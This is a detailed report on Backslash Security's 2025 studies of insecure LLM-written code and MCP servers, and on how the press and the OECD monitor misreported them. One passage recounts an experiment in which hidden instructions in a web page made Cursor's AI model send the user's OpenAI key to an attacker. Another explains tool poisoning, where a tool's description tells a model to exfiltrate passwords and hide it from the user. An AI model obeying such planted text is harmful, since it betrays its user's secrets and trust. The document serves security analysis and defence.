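# How Backslash Security's 2025 research on AI-written code and MCP servers was received

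## The April 2025 test of AI-written code and its coverage

In 2025 Backslash Security, an Israeli company that sells software for securing AI-assisted programming, published two studies of the risks of such programming. The first, in April, tested how often AI models write insecure code. The second, in June, scanned thousands of the small programs that connect AI models to tools and data.

Backslash was founded in 2022, is based in Tel Aviv and had raised $27 million by February 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Backslash Raises $19 Million to Secure Vibe Coding*. In April 2024 it offered a tool for "reachability analysis", which works out whether a program can ever run the flawed code it contains (Backslash Security, 2024). Two years later it called itself "the vibe coding security company" and sold a platform that shows a firm's security staff which AI coding tools its developers use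 and lets them impose rules on those tools (Backslash Security, 2026).

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an LLM in plain language, without reading much of the code it writes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. OpenSSF's *Vibe coding*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, excludes code that a human has reviewed. By March, the programmer Simon Willison was complaining that people were diluting the term by using it for all AI-assisted programming (Willison, 2025). Backslash uses it in that wide sense.

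The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also a non-profit, publishes secure-coding guidance and a list of the top ten web risks. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a tool or data source through MCP.

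### The design and the scores

Backslash's head of product, Amit Bismut, published the study on the company's blog on April 24. *Can AI “Vibe Coding” Be Trusted?* (Bismut, 2025) covers seven LLMs: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The main test used JavaScript, the standard programming language of web pages. Each model wrote code for tasks prone to one of ten security flaws, and Backslash recorded whether the flaw appeared.

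The test began with what Backslash calls a naive prompt, which asks for a feature without mentioning security. Bismut gives the example "Add a comment section for feedback". A comment section shows one visitor's text to others. If the text contains a script and the program does not neutralise it first, the script runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. The prompt does not mention this risk, so a model passes only if it adds the protection unasked.

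Bismut breaks the results down test by test for two models, the ones he calls the best and the worst.

| Test | What the flaw lets an attacker do | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Slip commands to the database into ordinary input | Secure | Secure |
| Cross-site scripting (backend) | Plant a script in pages that the server builds | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Cross-site scripting (frontend) | Plant a script through code that runs in the browser | Vulnerable | Secure |
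| Path traversal, reading | Read files outside the intended folder | Vulnerable | Secure |
| Path traversal, writing | Write files outside the intended folder | Vulnerable | Secure |
| Insecure file upload | Upload a harmful file, such as a program | Vulnerable | Secure |
| Denial of service | Overload the program until it stops responding | Vulnerable | Secure |
| Server-side request forgery | Make the server send requests to other machines | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
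| Command injection | Run commands on the host computer | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Cross-site request forgery | Make a logged-in user's browser act without the user's consent | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Total | | 10% | 60% |

Backslash then repeated the test with three kinds of security guidance. One prompt added the words "make sure you are writing secure code". Another told the model "to follow OWASP secure coding best practices". The third used Backslash's own rules, which are instructions for specific languages and CWE entries that an AI code editor such as Cursor can apply to a developer's requests. The scores give the share of results that were secure.

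| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | o1 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 60% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| "Secure code" | 100% | 100% | 70% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| OWASP | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Backslash's rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every score is a multiple of ten, which is consistent with ten pass-or-fail tests per model. If so, the seven models together passed 20 of 70 tests with naive prompts, 46 when the prompt asked for secure code and 57 when it mentioned OWASP. Adding one sentence that any developer could write cut the failures from 50 to 13, and Backslash's rules eliminated the remaining 13. The rules could not improve the scores of the two Claude models, which had already reached 100% with the vaguest security prompt. Those scores contradict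 Bismut's conclusion that "secure code can only be achieved through specific, security-focused prompts", though it is a fair description of the GPT models.

Backslash wrote the rules for specific CWE entries and then tested the models for specific CWE entries. If the rules name the flaws that the tests look for, the perfect scores show that a model can avoid a flaw when told which one to avoid. They don't show how the same models would do on flaws that the rules leave out, and ten tests are far too few to support Bismut's talk of "vulnerability-free code." The page ends by promoting the company's platform, which applies such guidance automatically.

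### Checking the study against its own figures

The ten tests cover eight weaknesses, because cross-site scripting and path traversal each appear twice. If a model has to pass both versions of a weakness to get credit for it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passes four of eight (50%, down from 60%) and GPT-4.1 passes one of eight (12.5%, up from 10%).

Bismut's name for his selection, "the top 10 CWEs", is also imprecise. The top six in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) include two that Backslash did not test, writing and reading outside the bounds of a program's memory. Leaving them out was reasonable, because these errors are typical of languages such as C and rarely arise in JavaScript. Still, a reader who hears that a model failed on nine of the top ten weaknesses will assume the ten came from a standard list, when Backslash chose them itself.

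A larger gap concerns how Backslash ran the tests. Bismut mentions a "set" of prompts for each weakness but doesn't say how many prompts each set held or how many times each model answered each one. This matters because LLMs usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield safe code on one run and unsafe code on the next. Randomness may explain why GPT-4.1 scored 90% when the prompt asked for secure code but 80% when it asked for OWASP practices, even though the OWASP request is more specific. Mentioning OWASP may instead have made the code less secure, but a single test that happened to come out the other way would produce the same difference.

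Bismut also does not explain who or what decided whether a piece of code was secure. Backslash could have attacked the running program, had an expert read the code, or used static analysis, a search of the source code for flaws without running it. Each method is prone to different errors, and static analysis in particular can flag code that is harmless in context. Bismut does not report whether the code worked, either. A model might have passed only because it left out half of the requested feature.

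In three places the text and the tables disagree:

- The text gives GPT-4o 65% with the OWASP prompt, where the table has 60%. Ten pass-or-fail tests cannot produce 65%. Either the figure is a slip, or Backslash counted in finer steps (13 of 20 trials, say) and rounded the table without mentioning it.
- The text names GPT-4.1 as the worst model with naive prompts, but GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o have the same 10%. Over all the prompts GPT-4.1 did much better than either of them.
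- Backslash also ran GPT-4.1 in Python and Java, and the text calls the Python code the most vulnerable. With naive prompts the model scored 30% in Python, 30% in Java and 10% in JavaScript, so JavaScript came out lowest. Python comes last only with the OWASP prompt, at 70% against 80% for the other two, which is a difference of one test.

The main comparison used only JavaScript, which was GPT-4.1's weakest language. Bismut singled out GPT-4.1 as the worst model, but he does not point out that its 30% score in Python or Java would have put it level with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main table. Backslash tested only GPT-4.1 in other languages, so it is unknown how the other six models' scores would have changed.

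How much weight can the ranking bear? Suppose, for the sake of an example, that the ten tests were ten independent trials. A Wilson interval then gives a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score. For a share p of n trials its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with p = 0.6 and n = 10, the middle of the range is 0.57 and the distance to either end is 0.26, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%. For GPT-4.1, with p = 0.1, it runs from about 2% to 40%. The ranges of the best and the worst model overlap.

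Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equally good. Because both models were given the same ten tests, comparing their results test by test is more precise. They differed on five tests, and Claude did better on all five. If the models were equally good and each difference was equally likely to favor either one, all five would favor the same model one time in sixteen. This suggests a real difference, but the evidence is weaker because Bismut picked the best and worst of seven models after seeing the scores, and chance alone will produce some gap between the top and bottom of any such list.

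These calculations are only illustrative, because Backslash chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random, and the two cross-site scripting tests are hardly independent of each other. But they give an idea of how little one can conclude from ten tests, when only one test separates Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Gemini 2.5 Pro with naive prompts.

The general finding is better supported than the ranking. All seven models failed at least four tests when the prompts didn't mention security, and all seven did better when security was mentioned. Veracode (2025), also a security company, similarly found that 45% of code samples from more than 100 models failed its security tests.

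The data cannot support a rate for everyday programming. Bismut writes that developers who leave security out of their prompts "will receive insecure and vulnerable code 40%-90% of the time". That range comes from the first row of the score table, which covers tasks that Backslash picked because they can lead to a known flaw. Many of the things developers ask for, such as a change to a page's layout or a function that sorts a list, involve no database, file system or outside input. The share of insecure answers over a normal working day could be far lower than 40%, and the study's data can't be used to estimate it.

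None of the seven models wrote code that was open to SQL injection. Bismut calls this the third most common weakness "in open source codebases", according to MITRE, and thinks the models' makers probably trained them specifically to avoid it. SQL injection is third in MITRE's 2024 list, but that list ranks the most dangerous weaknesses. It is based on 31,770 published vulnerability records from June 2023 to June 2024, not on a survey of open-source code, according to Help Net Security's *CWE top 25 most dangerous software weaknesses* (2024). Bismut's explanation about training is also a guess. Ordinary training might equally explain the result, since many programming tutorials now teach a way of querying databases that keeps the user's input separate from the command.

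### Press coverage

The fullest account was SC Media's *‘Vibe coding’ using LLMs susceptible to most common security flaws*, which appeared within days of the blog post. It covers nearly the whole score table, gives GPT-4o's score as the 60% in the table rather than the 65% in the text, and includes GPT-4.1's small drop with the OWASP prompt, which Bismut does not mention. It quotes only Bismut and no outside experts. He told the magazine that in the worst case an attacker could use such flaws to run code on the victim's machine, and so install backdoors or steal data.

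SC Media called SQL injection "the most common CWE flaw among open-source codebases", but Bismut had ranked it third. Cross-site scripting topped MITRE's 2024 list and remained first in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), where SQL injection rose to second. SC Media's error makes the models' clean record on SQL injection look more impressive than it was, because it implies that they avoided the most common flaw. Bismut's two worked examples suggest that most of the models failed on cross-site scripting, the top-ranked flaw.

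The other change is in what produced the perfect score. In the blog post, the prompt rules bring every model to 100%. The magazine credits the score to Backslash's MCP server, which the company was about to demonstrate the following week at the RSA Conference, a security trade event in San Francisco. The two may be closely connected, since an MCP server would be one way to deliver the rules to a model. But Bismut's table reports a test of the rules, while the magazine presents the result as a test of the product being launched. The article does attribute the claim to the company.

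Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* promotes Backslash's product less. It calls the company a vendor, names no product and omits the row of perfect scores, though it repeats the advice that security teams should write strict prompt rules. Its quotations again come only from the company, in this case from the blog post and Yossi Pik, Backslash's co-founder and chief technology officer. It is less careful with the figures. It repeats the 65% for GPT-4o, which a quick look at the table would have cast doubt on, and names GPT-4o as the worst model, whereas Bismut had named GPT-4.1.

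Tom Quinn's report for the technology news site DIGIT, *The Biggest LLMs Are Generating Vulnerable Code by Default*, contains the most serious error. It describes the naive prompts as "essentially just 'make sure you are writing secure code'", but that instruction belongs to the second condition, and the naive prompts omit it. Readers who accept this description will believe that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote insecure code in four tests out of ten after being asked for secure code, when it wrote no insecure code after that request. The article also states that only prompts aimed at specific CWE entries produced secure code, but a few lines later it gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score with security-focused prompts.

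Quinn also puts GPT-4o last, with GPT-4.1 "not faring much better". The two scored the same with naive prompts, but with the plain request for secure code, GPT-4o scored 20% and GPT-4.1 scored 90%. Quinn's wording obscures this 70-point gap, the largest in the table between any two OpenAI models other than GPT-4.5.

Some of these changes may have started at Backslash. DIGIT and Infosecurity Magazine both quote Pik as saying that AI-generated code "can feel like a nightmare" for security teams, which suggests that they worked from a prepared statement. Such a statement could also explain why both name GPT-4o as the weakest model. Naming GPT-4o would have been the better choice, since it shares last place with GPT-4.5 under every prompt except Backslash's rules. DIGIT also includes the second half of the quotation, which Infosecurity leaves out. In it, Pik recommends "a context-aware MCP server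 plugged into a purpose-built security platform", a fair description of what his company sells.

A month after the study, Backslash itself shortened the result. On the page for Backslash Security's *Securing AI-Generated Code and Vibe Coding IDEs Whitepaper* (2025), it wrote that without specific guardrails LLMs "generated insecure code up to 90% of the time". The 90% is the failure rate of the three weakest models when given naive prompts on ten chosen tests. The page mentions neither the tests nor that Claude passed them all after a one-line request. The study best supports Pik's more modest claim in an interview, BetaNews' *Rethinking AppSec for the AI era*, where he gave no percentage and said only that "top LLMs, by default, generate code with vulnerabilities".

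## The June 2025 scan of MCP servers and its coverage

Two months after testing code written by LLMs, Backslash Security scanned MCP servers, the programs that developers connect to LLMs. Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025) reported in *Threat Research*, a June 25 post on the company's blog, that the scan covered "thousands" of servers, about half of those available at the time. In a press release, which the Disaster Recovery Journal reprinted, the company put the number at more than 7,000, out of more than 15,000 in existence.

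These were programs that developers download and run on their own computers. Backslash analysed their published code, and neither the post nor the release mentions connecting to a server that anyone was using.

### What the scan found

The most common problem, found in "hundreds" of servers, was accepting connections on every network interface (0.0.0.0) instead of only from the same machine. Backslash named this NeighborJack because it lets in anyone on the same local network. "Dozens" of servers let a caller run arbitrary commands on the host computer. "Several" had both flaws, so anyone on the same network could take over the machine without a password.

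Backslash calls the command problem "Excessive Permissions & OS Injection", a category broader than command injection. It includes path traversal, which only sometimes lets an attacker run commands. The post's code example is a function that runs a piece of text as a command. A server meant to give an AI model a terminal needs such a function, and the danger depends on who can call it. Naamnih and Ginzburg don't say how many of the dozens were servers of this kind. Even these carry some risk when only the AI model can reach them, since text on a web page may lead the model to run a harmful command.

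Backslash also looked for deliberate attacks and found no "obviously malicious" server. It checked for backdoors, code that leaks secrets, tools that replace legitimate ones, and tool poisoning, which means hiding instructions to the AI model in a tool's description. It also checked for "rug pulls", in which an attacker swaps a tool's code at runtime. A scan of published code might find the mechanism for the swap, but it can't inspect code the attacker hasn't supplied yet.

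### Why 0.0.0.0 differs from 127.0.0.1

Many MCP servers don't listen on a network address, so their developers can't misconfigure one. These servers use the protocol's "stdio" (standard input and output) method, in which the AI application starts the server itself and exchanges messages with it through the operating system. The server opens no network port, so other computers can't connect to it. The alternative is HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP server waits for connections on a numbered port, and its developer has to choose which address it listens on.

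A computer usually has several network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi and a cable connection, each with its own address. It also has an internal one, 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which carries traffic only between programs on the same machine. Other computers can't connect directly to a server that listens only on 127.0.0.1. A server set to 0.0.0.0 listens on all the interfaces. The developer's own AI application can connect with either setting, so everyday use gives no sign that a server is also listening on Wi-Fi.

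Suppose a laptop in a café has the Wi-Fi address 192.168.1.20 and runs such a server on port 8000. Another customer scans the network, finds the open port, starts an MCP session and requests the list of tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that the protocol provides for this list, with each tool's description and inputs, and does not require authentication for it. The customer can then call a tool. A tool that looks up the weather does little harm. One that queries a company database with the developer's credentials lets the customer read what the developer can read, and one that runs commands gives the customer control of the laptop.

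This works only if the server is running, uses HTTP, and accepts requests without a password or token. The customer's computer must also be able to reach the laptop. A firewall on the laptop would prevent that, as would the separation between guests that some public networks enforce. An attack from elsewhere on the internet must also get past the home or office router, which normally blocks connections that nobody inside requested. A rented cloud machine with a public address may lack that protection.

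The flaw was well known before Backslash reported it. MITRE's *CWE-1327*, "Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address", entered the catalogue in December 2020 and lists a firewall among the remedies. The first MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already advised developers to bind local servers to 127.0.0.1, not 0.0.0.0, and to require authentication. The version of June 18, 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025), repeated the warning a week before Backslash published. Backslash added evidence that hundreds of developers had not followed this advice.

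Restricting access to 127.0.0.1 is not a complete defence either. In an attack called DNS rebinding, a malicious website first gives the browser its real address and then changes the record for its domain name to 127.0.0.1. The browser goes by the name, so it sends the site's next requests to the server on the visitor's own machine. For this reason, the specification requires HTTP servers to check where a request comes from. According to *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the MCP toolkit for Python left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default until version 1.23.0. Backslash advised developers to prefer stdio and otherwise to restrict access to 127.0.0.1. It also recommended access controls, which would help against DNS rebinding, but it did not recommend checking a request's origin.

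A later case shows that both flaws can occur together in real software. MCPJam inspector, a program for developing MCP servers, listened on 0.0.0.0 by default up to version 1.4.2. Rapid7, a security company, describes how one crafted web request could make the inspector install an MCP server and so run an attacker's code.

### What the counts leave out

Backslash published no exact number for any of its findings. It also doesn't say how it confirmed them, such as whether a person checked what a scanner flagged. This matters especially for NeighborJack, because 0.0.0.0 is sometimes the right setting. A server in a container, an isolated environment for running software, usually has to listen on 0.0.0.0 for anything outside the container to reach it. Whether strangers can reach it then depends on how the developer connects the container to the network, which may not be visible in the server's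 code.

The number of the 7,000 servers that use a network connection at all is also missing. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that 339 of 341 MCP clients, the applications that connect to servers, supported stdio, which needs no network port, in August 2025, while 95 supported the current form of HTTP. Although these figures count clients, they suggest that a server's developer could often do without a port. If only 1,400 of the 7,000 servers opened one and 500 of these listened on 0.0.0.0, the flaw would affect 7% of all the servers but 36% of those that could have it. Backslash's "hundreds" might therefore understate how often developers who have to choose this setting get it wrong.

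The scan also doesn't show how many of the servers were running. Some published servers don't start. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) tested 7,222 local open-source servers and found that 86.3% of those written in Python started, but only 11.9% of those written in Rust. Others may have no users, while a single popular server could be running on thousands of laptops, so the number of exposed machines could be far below or far above the number of flawed programs. Microsoft (2026) reported several exposed servers that gave strangers access to personnel systems and private code, but those were reachable remotely, whereas Backslash had scanned programs meant to run locally.

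The total of 15,000 is plausible, but counts differ by source. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* shows growth from 714 servers in January 2025 to 16,098 in July. The Stack, a technology news site that correctly reported Backslash's finding as "hundreds" of servers, cited a count of only 5,265 from PulseMCP, a directory of MCP servers. If that count were complete, Backslash would have scanned more servers than existed.

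### The MCP Server Security Hub

Backslash published its assessments in a free, searchable database, the MCP Server Security Hub. Bismut (2025) announced it in *Introducing The Backslash MCP Server Security Hub* on June 16, nine days before the findings were released. Visitors can look up a server by name without logging in and see its security score. The score is based on known vulnerabilities and their severity, the server's exposure to attack, and who published it. An entry also shows whether an attack could come over the network or only from the same machine.

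Bismut wrote that a visitor could use the score to "quickly determine whether it's safe to use" a server. Naamnih and Ginzburg also recommended checking the Hub first, but added that it contained findings only on unverified publishers. Backslash was still disclosing its findings on verified publishers privately, which is normal practice because it gives developers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. As a result, a verified publisher's server could have looked safe on the Hub while Backslash knew of a flaw in it, and people may be most likely to install servers from those publishers.

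*MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, a signal the researchers judged unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The press release called the Hub the "first and only" public resource of its kind, but it was no longer the only one by May 2026, when the start-up Manifold added scores for more than 7,700 servers to its own index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifold scores 7,700 MCP servers in Manifest expansion* (2026).

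### How 7,000 scanned servers became 7,000 exposed ones

The blog post describes the servers as "locally-executed". The press release omits that word and uses the term "public MCP servers" for servers whose code anyone can download. A reader who thinks of a server as a machine on the internet could easily conclude that all 7,000 were online.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of MCP Servers at Risk of RCE and Data Leaks* made that mistake a day later, describing the 7,000 as "currently accessible on the public Web". It also described more than 15,000 as "now in use worldwide", though the figure counts servers that exist. The article's next sentence casts doubt on the claim of public access. It reports that hundreds of the servers were exposed to anyone on the same local network, which would not be worth reporting if anyone could already reach them over the internet.

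On June 27 a brief in SC Media, crediting Infosecurity Magazine, presented the sample as a finding that more than 7,000 of over 15,000 servers "are exposed to the internet". In *Research*, a version for the magazine's British edition, Raywood repeated the claim without crediting Infosecurity, so his readers would assume it came from Backslash.

The same three articles put the number of servers with severe flaws, such as unchecked input, at about 70. The blog post and press release give only "dozens", which is consistent with that figure. Infosecurity Magazine may have obtained the figure from the company.

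ITPro's *MCP servers used by developers and 'vibe coders' are riddled with vulnerabilities* makes a different kind of error. It says Backslash found dangerous settings or careless code in about half of all existing MCP servers, which the article numbers at more than 15,000. Naamnih and Ginzburg had written that they covered about half of the available servers and, a few lines later, that they found a "startling number" of "dangerously misconfigured or carelessly built" ones. ITPro seems to have combined the two statements and mistaken the share scanned for the share with flaws. Its opening sentence correctly puts the number of flawed servers in the "hundreds".

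Some simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem. "Hundreds" can reasonably mean anything from 200 to 900.

| Claim | Number of servers | Share of the 7,000 scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Listening on 0.0.0.0 ("hundreds") | 200 to 900 | 3% to 13% |
| Severe flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine | about 70 | 1% |
| Misconfigured or carelessly built, according to ITPro | about 7,500 | 107% |

ITPro's figure, half of 15,000, is more than the roughly 7,000 servers that Backslash examined. For it to be right, practically all of those servers would have to be flawed. It is also at least eight times the highest number that "hundreds" could reasonably mean.

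Newsletters generalized the findings further. Decode AI's headline, *15,000+ AI Servers Exposed*, applied the problem to every MCP server. Aifrankly used NeighborJack to describe what is happening "inside most enterprise AI deployments", which Backslash never sampled.

### Attacks that nobody reported

Virtualization Review's *MCP Servers Hit by 'NeighborJack' Vulnerability and More* reported the numbers correctly but mistook code flaws for attacks. David Ramel wrote that threat actors "are hitting MCP servers with a variety of attacks" and that Backslash's report described this situation, but the report described flaws in code and no attacks. Ramel then listed the malicious patterns that Backslash had looked for, from tool poisoning to backdoors, without mentioning that Backslash had found no obviously malicious server. Anyone who read only the article would think the list described attacks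 under way.

Ramel's later version, THE Journal's *Report Finds Agentic AI Protocol Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks*, mentions only "attention from threat actors", but it places the vulnerabilities in MCP itself. That is partly right, because the protocol leaves authentication optional. But listening on 0.0.0.0 goes against the specification's advice, and running unchecked commands is a mistake in the individual server. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Protocol Is Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* is nearly identical and also by Ramel, so these three articles reflect one journalist's reading of the study.

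The most exact account is CSO Online's *Misconfigured MCP servers expose AI agent systems to compromise*. It describes the scanned servers as being "in public repositories", explains the difference between 127.0.0.1 and 0.0.0.0, and notes that servers are exposed to the internet only if there is no additional firewall. It also covers an experiment missing from the blog post. Backslash's researchers built an MCP server that extracts information from web pages, connected it to the code editor Cursor and pointed it at a page with instructions hidden in its title. Cursor's AI model followed the instructions and sent the user's OpenAI key, a password for a paid service, to a website they controlled. This attack needs no open port, so changing 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1 would not have stopped it.

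None of these articles includes an independent assessment of the scan. The only outside commentator quoted is James Sherlow of Cequence Security, another security vendor, who talks to Infosecurity Magazine about the rush to make systems accessible to AI. His remarks are about MCP in general, not Backslash's methods or figures.

### The OECD's entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. It distinguishes an "AI incident", in which harm has occurred, from an "AI hazard", in which harm could plausibly follow. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Widespread Vulnerabilities in AI MCP Servers Expose Organizations to Security Risks* states that researchers found that over 7,000 MCP servers "are misconfigured and publicly accessible". This makes the same error about access as Infosecurity Magazine. It also describes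 every server in the sample as misconfigured, a claim about flaws roughly as large as ITPro's.

The monitor labels the entry as a whole an "AI incident", and it also rated each of the four source articles. It classed the Infosecurity Magazine and SC Media articles as hazards because neither reported actual harm. It classed a DataBreachToday article and the ITPro story, which it had found on the sister site channelpro, as incidents.

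The monitor's reasons for its incident ratings are weak. It rated the ITPro story an incident because misuse "has already occurred or is ongoing, as hundreds of servers are affected", which treats having a flaw as suffering an attack. It gave the DataBreachToday story the same rating because the misconfigurations led to "security compromises or the potential for such compromises", but the potential for harm defines a hazard. The monitor used this second explanation, word for word, to justify the label on the whole entry.

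The page marks the summary and the reasoning as AI-generated, and a notice warns against reporting the page's contents as the OECD's official views. Backslash's findings describe a hazard under the monitor's own definitions. A researcher who used the label to count AI incidents would include a case in which Backslash reported no attack and no victim.

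## How the findings compare with other studies

Other researchers agree with Backslash that LLMs often write insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security, but disagree about how much a short security instruction helps. Published figures for the share of MCP servers that are insecure range from under 10% to over 90%, mainly because the studies count different things.

### Tests of AI-written code

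Veracode runs the largest of the code tests. Each model gets 80 tasks in four programming languages, each of which can be completed with secure or insecure code, and the instructions don't mention security. In 2025, more than 100 models wrote insecure code 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's July 2026 press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), gives an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. That average covers every model tested since the program began, so it would change slowly even if new models were much better, but most of the new ones were no better. Of the 11 models added in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%.

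Veracode's results for particular flaws closely match Backslash's. ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks* reported that in 2025 the models avoided SQL injection 80.4% of the time but cross-site scripting only 13.5%. A year later they avoided cross-site scripting 15% of the time, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026). All seven models that Backslash tested had passed for SQL injection, and the two with published test-by-test results had both failed for cross-site scripting in the backend. Because the rates differ so much between flaws, a study's average depends on its mix of tasks.

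The two companies' results differ on programming languages. The models Veracode tested passed 63% of the tests in Python and 30% in Java, while GPT-4.1 scored 30% in both languages in Backslash's tests. Backslash apparently ran only ten tests per language, so it could easily have missed a real gap.

Academic researchers have reported higher failure rates. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven AI tools the same 81 Python prompts. They found at least one flaw in 73% of the answers from Amazon CodeWhisperer and in 85% to 90% of the answers from each of the other six. The tools included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which both date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about 2026 models.

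The rates are high partly because the three researchers checked every answer for 12 types of flaw, not only the one that the prompt was likely to cause. If each type appeared independently in 15% of answers, 86% of answers (1 − 0.85¹²) would contain at least one. The count also includes faults that a developer might correct before release. About a quarter of the 995 flaws came from one setting, the debug mode of a Python toolkit for web applications, which is useful during development but dangerous on a public site. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check for six of the 12 types, although it had generated some of the code.

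Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave seven models 500 prompts and found flaws in 55.8% of the programs using COBALT, an analysis tool made by their own company, Cobalt AI. In an earlier set of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 162 (65%), while two other scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 19 (8%). Blain and Noiseux attribute the gap to blind spots in the other scanners. That is plausible for the 90 programs in which COBALT calculated a specific input that would cause the fault, but the other 72 only matched a risky pattern.

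| Test | Tasks | Languages | Insecure answers without a security instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backslash | apparently 10 | JavaScript | 40% to 90%, depending on the model |
| Veracode, 2026 models | 80 | four, including Python and Java | 32% to 50% |
| Morkonda and colleagues | 81 | Python | 73% to 90% |
| Blain and Noiseux | 500 | C and Python | 48% to 62% |

### The effect of a security instruction

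Backslash's most distinctive result was that adding one sentence asking for secure code more than halved the failures of the models it tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of insecure code fell from 70% to zero.

Blain and Noiseux ran a similar test with five models and 50 prompts. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) to tell the models to apply security best practices and guard against integer overflow, a type of arithmetic error. The number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 to 152 out of 250, or from 64.8% to 60.8%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 64% to 62%, a difference of one program.

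Both studies also tested GPT-4o and found similar drops in its rate of insecure code, from 90% to 80% in Backslash's test and from 66% to 58% in the other. The studies therefore disagree mainly about Claude, and the choice of tasks probably explains much of that disagreement.

Many of the tasks in *Broken by Default* required C, a language in which programmers have to reserve memory by hand. A program that stores n four-byte whole numbers needs to reserve 4 × n bytes. But 32-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2³², so if n is 2³⁰ + 1, the computer gets 4 instead of 2³² + 4. The program then reserves room for one number but writes more than a billion, overwriting adjacent memory. JavaScript reserves memory automatically, so Backslash's tests could not have included this flaw.

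Before the instruction, COBALT flagged 80 of the 87 C programs but only half of the 163 Python programs. With the instruction, code for authentication and cryptography improved modestly, while memory handling hardly changed. An instruction may work better when the fix is familiar, such as sanitizing a visitor's text before displaying it, than when most programmers write the line insecurely.

The scoring differs too. Backslash does not say how it judged its code. COBALT reports an overflow if any value of n would cause one in 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, which is more than enough for a number like the one above, so some of these flaws may be harmless in practice. Others are real, since Blain and Noiseux triggered six of the seven flaws they picked to test.

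Even so, their experiment casts doubt on Backslash's broader conclusion that rules aimed at specific flaws produce secure code. Their instruction named integer overflow, and the models still produced it. Morkonda and colleagues likewise write that asking for secure code helps only some of the time, though they give one example in which a precise request worked. When asked for a program that checks whether a website responds, IBM's watsonx wrote seven lines open to command injection. When they told it to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote 36 lines with the necessary checks.

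Neither Backslash nor Blain and Noiseux report whether the secured code still worked. Veracode reports that nearly all its models' code compiles, but a program that does nothing can also compile. Suppose a model writes ten working upload features, three of them secure. When told to write secure code, it writes ten that no attacker can exploit, but four of them reject every file. Its security score rises from 30% to 100%, while the share of programs that are both secure and usable rises only to 60%. To detect such failures, a tester has to use each program as intended as well as attack it. Without that check, a perfect score like those in Backslash's table may overstate how much the instruction helped.

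### Tool poisoning

Backslash's scan of MCP servers mostly found faults in their code and settings. Invariant Labs, another security company, had described a different danger, tool poisoning, in April 2025 (date from mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026*, 2026). Tool poisoning works because an AI model learns what a tool does by reading its description.

Suppose a developer installs a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's author has used its description to instruct the model to open a file of passwords, send the contents along with the numbers, and not mention this to the user. The developer sees a correct sum, and the author receives the passwords.

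The code of a poisoned tool can be flawless, so neither a scan for servers that listen on 0.0.0.0 nor a search for command injection would detect the poisoning. Connecting through stdio doesn't help, because the model still receives the harmful text in the tool's description. NeighborJack exposes an honest developer's server to strangers on the same network, whereas tool poisoning requires a dishonest author or someone who has gained control of the tool. A developer can fix NeighborJack by changing one address, but tool poisoning has no equivalent fix because a model has to read the descriptions to use the tools.

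### Three measurements of MCP servers

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025. They analysed only the 583 that at least ten users had starred, or bookmarked, on the code-sharing site GitHub. SonarQube, a general static analysis tool, found vulnerabilities in 42 of them (7.2%). Half of these servers had passwords or access keys in their code.

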